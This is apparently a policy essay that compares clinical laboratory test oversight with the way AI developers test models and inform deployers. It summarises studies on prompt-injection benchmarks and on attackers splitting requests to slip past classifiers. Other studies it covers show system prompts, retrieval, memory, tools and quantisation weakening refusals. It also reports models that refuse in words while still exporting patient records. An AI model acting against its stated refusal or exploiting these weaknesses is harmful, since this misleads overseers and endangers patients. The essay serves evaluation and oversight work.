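One such scheme covers PD-L1, a protein on some tumour cells. Pathologists stain a slice of the tumour and estimate what percentage of its cells take up the stain. Doctors use that percentage to help decide which lung cancer patients receive certain immunotherapies, so a patient can miss out on a treatment if the stain is too weak. Pembrolizumab, for example, was available on its own as a first treatment only to patients with PD-L1 on more than half of their tumour cells.

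*External quality assessment demonstrates that PD‐L1 22C3 and SP263 assays are systematically different* (Dodson, Parry and colleagues, 2019) reports three rounds of a British scheme between March 2017 and January 2018. Each laboratory received unstained slides, stained them with its usual method and sent them back. Four experts then scored every slide without knowing one another's scores. Some laboratories used an approved kit based on an antibody called 22C3, while others used the same antibody in their own procedure. The second group would roughly count as modifiers under CLIA, although the scheme runs outside it.

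In the pilot round, 1 of the 7 laboratories with the 22C3 kit failed, compared with 6 of the 11 that used their own 22C3 version. These groups are so small that, if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the kit's favour about 11% of the time. The evidence is stronger when the other antibodies are included. Across the whole round, 3 of 24 laboratories with approved kits failed, compared with 11 of 19 with their own methods, and chance would produce a gap like that only about once in 500 rounds.

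Dodson and colleagues used the pilot to work out their marking criteria, so it may have been unusually hard for every laboratory. The overall pass rate rose from 67% of 43 laboratories in the pilot to 81% of 69 in run A, the next round, and 82% of 76 in run B, the last. For those later rounds, the most useful comparison between kits and laboratories' own versions comes from a weakly positive tumour sample, close to the point where a small difference in staining can change a patient's treatment.

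| Round | Result compared | 22C3 kit | Laboratory's own 22C3 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Failed the round | 1 of 7 | 6 of 11 |
| Run A | Weak sample scored at 5% or more | 13 of 14 | 4 of 11 |
| Run B | Weak sample scored at 5% or more | 15 of 17 | 7 of 9 |

In run A, the laboratories' own versions stained the weak sample noticeably less than the kit did. By run B, the difference had nearly disappeared. The laboratories may have improved their methods after seeing their earlier marks, or the worst performers may have switched to a kit or left the scheme. Either way, the results suggest that laboratories' own versions can start out badly and that outside samples can show which ones need work. They don't support the idea that a laboratory's own version must always be worse than the kit.

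Two approved products also gave different results on the weak sample. In run A, 12 of the 28 laboratories using the approved kit for another antibody, SP263, scored the sample below 1%, while none of the 14 using the 22C3 kit did. Dodson and colleagues note that 1% is one of the thresholds that matter for treatment. Two hospitals could each follow their kit maker's instructions exactly and still reach different decisions about the same patient. A short check against the maker's own figures would not reveal this, because each hospital would compare its results with a different maker's claims.

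The evidence from genetic tests is more favourable to laboratories. AMP (2026), an association of molecular pathologists, told CMS that proficiency surveys have shown "excellent performance" by laboratory-developed molecular tests for a decade or more. It cites a 2018 paper in *JAMA Oncology* in which Kim, Bartley and colleagues compared laboratory-developed tests with FDA-approved assays for changes in three cancer genes, BRAF, EGFR and KRAS. It also cites a 2019 analysis by Merker and colleagues, who found very high agreement between laboratories that sequence tumour genes. AMP's members develop such tests, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the samples and grades in the surveys came from outside the laboratories.

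The two bodies of evidence may be less contradictory than they look. A gene test usually reports whether a particular change is present, whereas a PD-L1 test gives a percentage, and a slightly weak stain can move the result across a threshold. In the British scheme, kits and laboratories' own methods gave similar results on tumours that were clearly negative or strongly positive, but differed on the weak sample. The harm a modification does therefore seems to depend on how close the cases are to a cutoff, and an average score over easy samples could hide the problem completely.

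None of these schemes covers the tests that might worry a regulator most, which are those that only one hospital performs. Organisers need enough laboratories running the same kind of test to compare their results. Without that comparison, the hospital has to find its own way of checking the test's accuracy twice a year.

### Sixteen years of HPV panels

A longer record comes from tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), some types of which cause cervical cancer. *Global Performance of Human Papillomavirus Typing, Screening, and Evaluation* (Arroyo Mühr, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from an international scheme that sent laboratories 43 blinded samples in each round. To count as fully proficient, a laboratory had to detect every required type at a set concentration and report no type that was absent. Some laboratories tried several methods, so the scheme counts datasets, each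 from one laboratory using one method.

| Year | Fully proficient datasets | Datasets from commercial tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 26.0% | 60.0% |
| 2011 | 40.3% | 57.5% |
| 2014 | 60.1% | 77.7% |
| 2017 | 68.1% | 80.9% |
| 2019 | 47.3% | 80.0% |
| 2021 | 74.9% | 86.3% |
| 2024 | 81.1% | 88.8% |

The rise is impressive, and softer marking doesn't explain it, because Arroyo Mühr and colleagues applied the current ban on false positives to the older rounds as well. But the scheme had no comparison group of laboratories that never took part, and much else changed over those 16 years.

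The move from laboratories' own methods to commercial tests can't explain all of the improvement, because results from commercial tests also improved. In 2008, commercial tests produced 60% of the datasets, but only 26% of all datasets were fully proficient, so at most 43% of the commercial ones were. In 2024, at least 79% of the commercial datasets were fully proficient, even if every dataset from a laboratory's own method was too. Better products may account for some of this, because newer tests had replaced the most popular test of the early rounds.

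The mix of participating laboratories also changed. The first round had 54 laboratories, and only ten of the 2024 participants had also taken part in 2008. A separate panel for cervical screening began in 2022, and most screening laboratories moved to it. If the laboratories that stayed were more specialised, the average would have risen even if no laboratory had improved.

The fall in 2019 is the most puzzling part of the record. (Full proficiency that year was 47.3% according to the article's table and 42% according to its text.) The share of commercial tests barely changed between 2017 and 2019, and the false positives came from several products. Arroyo Mühr and colleagues suspect that some laboratories had departed from protocols or let samples contaminate one another. They credit the recovery to the return of annual panels in 2021. However, results had already recovered in the 2021 panel,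 before the laboratories could have learned anything from a second one. New participants could also explain part of the recovery, since the number of laboratories taking part had risen from 78 to 132.

Arroyo Mühr and colleagues, who run the scheme and so naturally think well of it, report that failures sometimes came from how a laboratory carried out a test and not from the test itself. Even on a sceptical reading, the panels exposed a problem that no manufacturer's specification would have revealed. This is a good reason for a local check even when the laboratory has modified nothing. For similar reasons, an outside body could send the same set of prompts to many AI deployers.

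The screening panel also suggests the opposite risk, that a check can be too strict. In its first round, all 19 laboratories using a product called Hybrid Capture 2 failed to detect the two most dangerous types of HPV at the required concentration. The product had FDA approval and was working as its maker stated, but the panel's threshold was about a tenth of the product's stated limit of detection. Large randomised trials had already supported the product's use in screening. In a study that Arroyo Mühr and colleagues cite, only 3 of 49 cancers involving those two types had followed a sample with less virus than the product could detect.

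So a test can fail an analytical standard and still be useful for patients. The organisers added an easier sample for these laboratories in 2023 and are now working out which thresholds make medical sense. Most laboratories soon stopped using the product, which probably explains part of the rise in full proficiency on the screening panel, from 81.0% in 2022 to 94.7% in 2024.

### The 2026 request for information

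On 16 July 2026, CMS and CDC published a request for information on whether to update the CLIA regulations, many of which date from 1992. The request itself changes no rules, but the agencies may propose changes after the response period ends on 14 September.

*CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026), from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, details the agencies' questions about modified tests. The agencies ask what difficulties laboratories have in establishing a test's performance and deciding what is good enough, which modifications laboratories commonly make to cleared tests, and whether newer methods have important characteristics that the regulations omit. Their examples of such characteristics include clinical validity, although asking about it does not make it a requirement. The question about common modifications suggests that the agencies still have no good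 count of them, more than 20 years after the present rule took effect.

The agencies also ask how laboratories use AI to interpret results and how they verify that it works. Another question concerns businesses that analyse genetic data or digital images without handling a sample. Epstein Becker Green describes a general consensus that CLIA does not currently apply to them.

The regulations' definition of a test system does not mention software, which is part of the difficulty. A working group of the federal advisory committee CLIAC (2024) wanted the definition to include any algorithm that helps generate a result. Under that definition, changing the algorithm could count as modifying the test. The Department of Health and Human Services dissolved the committee in 2025.

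Pathologists replied that the existing system is a sound baseline but depends on what makers disclose. *CLIA’s future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026) argues that a laboratory can't adequately validate or monitor an AI system if the maker withholds essential information as proprietary. CAP's letter to the health department in February had said that pathologists need to know what data the developer trained the system on, how it performed, where it fails, and whether it keeps changing after installation. CAP had also urged the FDA in 2025 to make manufacturers include a verification procedure and target figures in the labelling of AI devices. A laboratory needs those figures for a short check, and CAP evidently did not think it could count on makers to supply them voluntarily.

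Observers disagree about whether the agencies will tighten or loosen oversight. Lippiello and Maitland (2026), in *The Future of Lab Compliance*, advise laboratories to plan for tougher oversight, possibly including more detailed validation requirements. The pathologist Sundling (2026), in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, cites a report from ASCP, a professional society for pathologists and laboratory staff, that CMS was expected to propose loosening the rules.

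The second prediction began to look more likely in October 2026. By then, CMS had proposed to drop the board certification requirement for doctoral scientists who direct high-complexity laboratories, according to ADLM (2026), which strongly opposes the change. Those laboratories are the ones that modify tests and develop their own, so their directors approve studies that no outsider will read before patients receive results.

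## What frontier developers test and what they tell deployers

For a general-purpose model, the closest equivalent to a test maker's leaflet is the system card, a report the developer publishes with the model on how it was tested and what the results were. The FDA's review has no close equivalent. Developers in the United States and the EU can release a model without any agency's approval, and they arrange much of the outside testing themselves.

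### What two recent system cards cover

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) is 212 pages long and covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser safeguards in areas such as biology, and is available only to vetted users. The tests cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias, deception and many general skills, including medicine. They also cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

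The results describe several versions of the model, and a deployer has to work out which one most resembles its own. In the exercises on chemical and biological weapons, experts generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training, because refusals would have hidden what the model can do. For harmful requests, Anthropic tested the finished model both without a system prompt and with the one it uses on claude.ai, its own chat service. For prompt injection, it tested Fable 5.1 together with classifiers, programs that block risky requests or pass them to an older model.

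Adding the claude.ai system prompt raised the model's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, so failures fell from about 1 in 19 to about 1 in 210. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share that the model handled appropriately rose from 60% to 94%. The margins of error were 14 and 7 points, which suggests that Anthropic used only about 50 conversations, if these are 95% intervals.

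A hospital that writes its own prompt can't assume that either figure applies to its system. Anthropic encourages customers in sensitive settings to add safeguards comparable to its own. It left some of its production safeguards out of these tests, so the hospital's results could be better or worse than the published ones.

The prompt-injection figures are even harder to apply. In one coding test, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts. But the classifiers had sent 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the figure almost entirely measures that model. None of the attacks worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, about half of the coding runs went to Opus 4.8, compared with under 10% of runs involving other tools. The share of a hospital's requests that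 each model answers will depend on what the hospital asks for.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days after Anthropic published its card. OpenAI built its main tests of harmful requests around difficult cases from real use that its existing models were not yet handling well, and ran them without the safeguards that surround the model in its products. It warns that error rates on these cases do not represent ordinary use, and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. The tests are a reasonable way to show that GPT-6 Astra is safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how often the model will fail on its wards.

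### Which figures a deployer could reproduce

To repeat a test, a deployer needs the questions, the scoring method and a version of the model set up in the same way. The table applies these three requirements to some of Anthropic's results.

| Result | Version tested | Questions | Could a deployer repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations (HealthBench): 66.7% | Fable 5.1 with classifiers, falling back to Claude Opus 5 | Public | Yes, with the same grading model |
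| Social bias (BBQ), questions with enough context: 89.9% correct | Finished model, no system prompt | Public | Yes |
| Political even-handedness: 98.3% | Finished model, no system prompt | Public | Roughly, since the grader is an unspecified Claude model |
| Harmless responses to harmful requests: 94.67% | Finished model, no system prompt | Not in the card | No |
| Prompt injection in coding: 9.26% of attacks succeed | Fable 5.1 with classifiers, falling back to Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's | Not without Gray Swan |
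| Long virology tasks: 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1 | In some cases an earlier helpful-only version | Not in the card | No |

The HealthBench score comes closest to a manufacturer's specification. The test has 5,000 conversations about health, and another AI model grades the answers against more than 48,000 criteria written by experts. Anthropic reports the grader (Claude Opus 4.8), the model's settings, and that it averaged five trials with no tools or special instructions. A hospital could rerun some of the conversations and expect a similar score. It would need to use the same grader, because another model might mark more strictly, and treat length the same way, because penalising long answers lowers the score from 66.7% to 60%.

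BBQ doesn't need an AI grader, because each question has a fixed answer. If a deployer asked a random sample of 500 questions that give enough context, the model's score would normally fall within about 2.6 points of the published 89.9%. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.4%, so the deployer could very likely tell from this small sample if a supplier had connected the wrong model.

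This is about as much as a laboratory learns from its short check of a cleared assay, and it is useful because set-ups are sometimes faulty. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the test. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason, because a default setting had changed. If specialists make these mistakes, a hospital's software supplier can too.

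Results on public tests like these could therefore serve as performance specifications, but mainly for confirming that the deployer has the right model and has set it up properly. They are weak evidence of whether the model will refuse dangerous requests. Deployers can't repeat most of the tests that do cover refusals.

Developers have good reasons to keep some questions private. A model can learn the answers to a published test during training, or look them up. For Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, Anthropic blocked around 70 web addresses, presumably to stop the model from finding the answers online. Questions about weapons may also be dangerous to publish. But if the questions are private, a deployer can't check the percentage that the developer reports. A developer could supply a small sample of its refusal tests with the expected pass rate, much as assay makers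 supply samples of known value.

An outside body can also hold the test questions. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps some of its reasoning puzzles semi-private, and it verified Fable 5.1's score of 90% on one set, ARC-AGI-2. Deployers who can't rerun that test therefore don't have to rely on Anthropic alone for the result. The same arrangement would suit tests of refusals, which matter more to a hospital than performance on puzzles.

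Even if a developer published its weapons tests in full, a deployer could not reproduce the results, because ordinary customers can't get the helpful-only version of the model. The deployer has to accept the results from the developer or from someone the developer has given access.

### How a system card differs from a package insert

The FDA's labelling rule for laboratory tests, 21 CFR 809.10, requires a package insert to give the test's intended use, procedure, limitations, expected values and performance characteristics such as accuracy and precision. The insert for a glucose assay can be quite short because the assay measures one substance and the maker can compare its readings with those of an established reference method.

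No card could give a figure for every use of a model. For a hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes, the nearest figure in Anthropic's card is probably 74.2% on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 physician-written conversations that cover clinical consultations, documentation and research. The hospital can't tell from a combined score across all three how often a summary will leave out a diagnosis.

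Many of the tests also lack anything like a reference method. Anthropic asked experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a chemical weapon. Two of them judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The helpful-only version scored 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario of a simulated online influence campaign. Anthropic called this result inconclusive, partly because the score was close to the maximum and partly because another model simulated the people being influenced.

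Anthropic sets cut-off scores in advance for some tests. On a virology quiz, for example, it treats any score at or above the experts' average of 0.221 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. But it relies on a broad judgement of the evidence to decide whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which discusses the card for the next version, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model falls short of the threshold for replacing these experts, but wants Anthropic to clarify what result would have crossed it.

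The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released that next version on 9 November, ten weeks after the September card, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A laboratory may use the same glucose assay for years, but a deployer that upgrades with every release needs new specifications each time.

### What EU law makes developers hand over

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare two sets of documentation. One is for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems. The developer gives the other, on request, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

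The European Commission says developers must give downstream providers information about a model without waiting to be asked. This information covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy and architecture, the inputs and outputs it handles, and the instructions and tools needed to integrate it. It also covers the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the developer selected that data.

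Neither that list nor Annex XII of the Act, which sets the minimum contents of the downstream documentation, includes evaluation results. Annex XII mentions testing only in connection with data, so a developer could describe where its test data came from without disclosing how the model scored. Article 53 does include evaluation results in the documentation for the AI Office. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must give the AI Office a detailed account of how they evaluated the model.

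A downstream provider could still argue that it is entitled to some results. Article 53 requires the documentation to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, which is hard to do without any test figures. But the same article protects developers' trade secrets, and the Act doesn't spell out how to balance the two.

The duty also doesn't cover every organisation that needs the information. If the San Diego case had happened in the EU, OpenAI would have owed the documentation to Epic, the downstream provider, not to the hospital. Developers of free and open-source models may be exempt unless the model has systemic risk. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model, as Aarau did with Mixtral, might have only what the developer chose to publish. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but developers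 have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025.

Most deployers therefore depend on the public system card for test results. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act goes further here than Article 53 by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but these summaries need not include any figures that a hospital could reproduce.

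### Usage policies as a statement of intended use

The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every proper use, so it usually lists prohibited uses and attaches conditions to some others. Anthropic, for example, says its Usage Policy sets out prohibited uses and the requirements for high-risk uses.

Those requirements pass duties to the deployer. For instance, a business whose service is open to children must add safeguards. In the version of the policy that took effect in September 2025, a deployer offering advice in fields such as healthcare or law had to have a qualified professional review it before it reached the recipient, and had to disclose that AI was involved. These conditions applied to consumer products but not to dealings between businesses. Under that wording, a hospital that sent patients AI-written advice would have needed a clinician to check it first, while a tool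 whose summaries only physicians read might have been exempt.

The September card also includes a disclaimer that Claude "is not intended to diagnose or treat any medical condition". A statement like that for an assay would make diagnosis an off-label use and require the full study, but its effect for a model is much less clear. The same card reports how well Fable 5.1 handles clinical consultations, and hospitals are an obvious market for it.

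A usage policy is therefore only a partial substitute for an intended-use statement. It makes the deployer responsible for certain precautions, but it doesn't provide evidence that those precautions are enough. A hospital that requires a physician to read every summary would still have to find out for itself how many errors a busy physician misses.

### Who checks the developers' claims

Developers now use a fair number of outside testers. METR, an independent evaluator, tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment of the risk from automated AI research. Two contractors, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, tried to get Fable 5.1 to help with cyberattacks. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts. Government institutes are also involved. The British and American institutes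 helped create Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, and Mowshowitz discusses the November card's section on testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

Anthropic decides how much access these testers get. As a security measure, it now requires them to leave its blocking classifiers on, though it gives some of them versions of the model that haven't been trained to refuse. Leaving the classifiers on helps deployers because testers examine the product more or less as customers receive it, but testers learn less about what the underlying model would do if someone got past the classifiers.

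In its card, Anthropic also decides which of the testers' findings count as failures. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible failures of the safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one involved only activity its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into harmless-looking requests. Six of those produced no working attack, and the remaining four succeeded only with help from a second, weaker model. This explanation is detailed and quite plausible, but it comes from the company being tested, whereas in a proficiency scheme for laboratories the organiser grades the answers.

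Some outside evaluators get access to a developer's internal data. METR used such data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* to estimate how much faster the company was progressing. Mowshowitz puts the estimate at about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. The estimate is directly relevant to Anthropic's own safety threshold, because the company placed Mythos 5.1 below that threshold partly because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

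Anthropic then released Mythos 5.2 with a card that again placed the model below the threshold, a decision that Mowshowitz disputes. The day after the release, the company stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR could publish its estimate, but an evaluator in its position has little formal power, and both decisions were Anthropic's to make.

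The EU has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk. These are mostly powers to intervene, and a developer does not need the Commission's approval before it starts selling a model.

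Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes proposals for a more formal system: independent organisations that would certify models against specific claims, evaluators based inside AI companies, a single independent or semi-independent testing body, and a government body that would approve systems before release. It also warns that a badly designed scheme could protect companies more than the public. A New York City law passed in 2021 requires audits of AI hiring tools, but it appears to be too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

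### Whether outside review can stand in for clearance

The best argument for relying on outside evaluators is speed. FDA review delayed the newborn-sequencing projects by ten months on average, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. A review as slow as the FDA's would often finish after the developer had replaced the model. Specialist evaluators can test each release as it appears, and they have skills that a new agency would take years to build.

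Clearance would also be hard to define for a product with no single stated use. An evaluator could instead check one narrow claim, such as how often the model refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests. If the evaluator tested the version that customers receive and published its method, a deployer could reasonably rely on the result, much as a laboratory relies on a cleared figure for accuracy.

Evaluations reduce risk only if developers act on the findings, and there is little public evidence that they do. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It identified 179 findings that met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no public record of the company taking a specific and proportionate step in response,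 such as changing the model or restricting access.

That figure probably overstates the neglect, because the researchers counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it to the finding. Companies may fix some problems quietly. But even if they had quietly fixed half of the 154, more than 40% of the significant findings would have gone without a proper response. A deployer can't see quiet fixes, so it can't tell whether a published problem still affects the model it uses.

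Governments have also done little in response to adverse findings about AI models. The Belfer Center tracked 211 such findings and found some take-up in policy for 40, but binding action in only one case. When the FDA finds a serious problem with a new assay, it can keep the product off the market until the maker addresses the problem. No evaluator of AI models has shown comparable influence. The Belfer Center recommends formal arrangements for access, response and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as drugs and transport.

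Outside review can therefore support particular claims about a model, but so far it is a weak substitute for clearance. Outside evaluators have also concentrated on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and few test tasks like writing a discharge summary. If regulators applied the laboratory rule strictly, even deployers that had not modified the product would have to do a full study, because no outside body has cleared it. A hospital could test the model on its own patients' notes, but it could not repeat the weapons tests and would still have to decide how far to trust the developer on those.

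## Which changes to a model make the developer's results unreliable

Even a developer's best results come from testing the model as the developer set it up, and nearly every deployer changes that setup. If CMS's definition of a modification were applied to a general-purpose model, it would cover almost everything a deployer does, including writing a system prompt. Recent experiments give a better idea of which changes affect a model's safety, and by how much.

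Williams and colleagues point out two ways a change can raise a model's risks. Even by accident, it can weaken the safeguards, so that the model answers requests it used to refuse, or add capability, which makes the model's answers more useful, including to someone who wants to cause harm.

Weakening a model's safeguards and adding to its dangerous abilities undermine different results. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, and that even a version without refusals could give little help with a chemical weapon. If a hospital then fine-tunes the model and the refusal rate falls to 60%, the 95% figure no longer holds. The chemical weapons finding still does if the model has learned nothing relevant, because the developer tested a version that did not refuse. If the hospital instead connects the model to a toxicology library, the refusal rate may stay at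 95% while the model becomes able to give more help with a weapon than the developer reported. Researchers have mostly studied the weakening of safeguards, probably because refusals are easier to measure than gains in dangerous ability.

### System instructions

A system prompt can change how a model handles harmful requests, as the claude.ai prompt did in Anthropic's tests. A prompt could do this by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making it refuse more requests of all kinds.

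Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these explanations with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. They gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Some of the requests were harmful and others only sounded harmful. For each model and type of prompt, they measured the share of harmful requests it refused (H) and the share of harmless requests it refused (F). They then calculated two numbers:

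d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling the two kinds of request apart. A lower c means it refuses more readily.

The prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.553 when the prompt told the model to answer and 0.302 when it told the model to refuse. All 13 models had a lower c when told to refuse. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, which is fairly typical of the study, the average change in c would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. The changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. Clearer instructions also made models more likely to refuse without reliably improving their judgement.

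The prompt changes how readily a model refuses but has little effect on how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so the developer's refusal rates no longer apply when a hospital uses its own prompt. A hospital that adds a stern safety instruction should expect more unnecessary refusals, which matter when a physician asks about overdoses.

The evidence is stronger for the ten open-weight models, which answered 850 requests under each prompt, than for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 28 to 30. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) also found a large effect. Telling a model to act as a "Safety Monitor" raised its refusals on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%, though some of that increase could also come from the model becoming more cautious in general.

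### Retrieved documents and stored memories

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, compared eleven models with and without retrieval, which grounds a model's answers in documents that the deployer trusts. They found that retrieval could make a model less safe, even when a safe model received safe documents. Two explanations are plausible. Documents on a dangerous subject might lead the model to recall harmful details from its training. Or any long input might make the model less safe, because developers do most of their safety training on short exchanges.

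*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested these explanations by putting 346 harmful questions to five open models, either with no documents or with one of three sets of Wikipedia articles. One set contained the answer, another covered the same topic without the answer, and the third covered unrelated, harmless subjects. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly.

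| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Adding unrelated documents made every model safer, so a long input alone does not weaken the safeguards. But part of the improvement came from models replying that the documents did not contain the answer. A model that declines for that reason may well comply once someone adds the right document.

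Documents on the same topic had little effect on most of the models, but Qwen was the main exception. Automated judges rated its answers harmful more often with these documents than with none, and in one case it noted that the documents lacked the answer and then supplied one anyway. Without documents, Qwen was the third safest of the five models by the judges' ratings, but it was the least safe when the documents contained the answer. A hospital that chose a model by published refusal rates could therefore pick the wrong one for a system that retrieves documents.

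Documents that contained the answer had the largest effect, at least roughly tripling the number of correct answers to harmful questions. This is mostly added capability, although it also shows that the models did not refuse reliably. Retrieval also raised accuracy on harmless questions from under 10% to over 80% in every model. A deployer therefore mainly needs to know what is in its collection. A set of discharge notes probably adds little dangerous knowledge, but a pharmacology archive might add some.

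These models are small by current standards, and the experiment used none of the filters that a commercial service might add. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Terms like these also make it harder for a hospital to check its own system.

Some products also store facts about each user and add them to later conversations. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that even harmless memories made attacks more successful in most categories of harm. Memory systems that recalled detailed episodes weakened safety more than those that kept abstract summaries, so the memory's design seems to matter as well as its contents.

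### Tools and scaffolds

Developers often measure refusals in plain conversation, but a model with tools can also do harm through its actions. In a test described in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), five models received 384 harmful requests, first in chat and then with tools switched on. Depending on the model, between 11% (Command-R-7B) and 54% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe action when it had tools. Chance could account for some of this, because a model can respond differently to the same request, but it probably doesn't explain a rate as high as 54%.

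A model can even refuse in words while carrying out the request. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools for work in six regulated fields. In one pharmaceutical case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while querying and exporting patients' records.

Cartagena and Teixeira also varied the system prompt. One version told the model to check that each action was authorised, another told it to use all the available tools without hesitation, and a third was neutral. The share of runs without a forbidden action varied across the prompts by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 points for the most sensitive. A well-meaning software team could easily write an instruction to use tools freely. Even with the cautious prompt, models refused in words but acted anyway in 219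 cases.

Most of the requests in that study were attempts to trick the model, and any use of certain sensitive tools counted as forbidden, so the figures don't predict how often an ordinary hospital assistant would take a harmful action. They do show that a model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to its actions. Software that blocked forbidden actions reduced leaks of personal information in all six models, although the models attempted those actions just as often. A deployer can therefore limit the damage without changing the model's behaviour.

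Scaffolds that only organise the model's reasoning seem to matter less. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) followed a plan registered in advance and scored 60,112 answers from six leading models of early 2026. The questions covered bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One scaffold let the model reason in steps with a few simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise its answers. Averaged over all models and questions, the scores with each of these scaffolds were within two percentage points of the scores from using the model directly.

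A third scaffold, called map-reduce, lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. It splits each question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the results. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and splitting them usually removed the answer options, so the copies were effectively answering a different kind of question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that removing the options changed most safety scores by about 5 to 20 points even without this scaffold. Much of the 7.3-point drop may therefore come from the missing options rather than from less safe behaviour.

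The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. So a deployer can't learn much about its own combination of model and scaffold from even the reassuring averages. Gringras also didn't test outside tools, such as web search, and this may be why the effects were smaller than in the studies of actions.

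None of these experiments measured whether a scaffold makes a model more dangerous by making it more capable. But if a deployer's scaffold makes the model more capable than the developer's did, the developer's dangerous-capability results may be too low.

### Compressing the weights

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may need to make it smaller. Quantisation does this by storing each weight less precisely. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4, for example, shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size. Deployers don't quantise a model to change what it refuses, and they usually check only that the compressed version still writes well.

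Checking a compressed model's text quality can miss a large drop in how often it refuses requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests six models compressed in several ways, the largest with about 7 billion weights. Eleven of the compressed versions used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. In seven of these eleven versions, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. In the worst case, a small Llama model's refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8. Milder compression, to roughly 5, 6 or 8 bits, changed refusal rates by less than 3 points.

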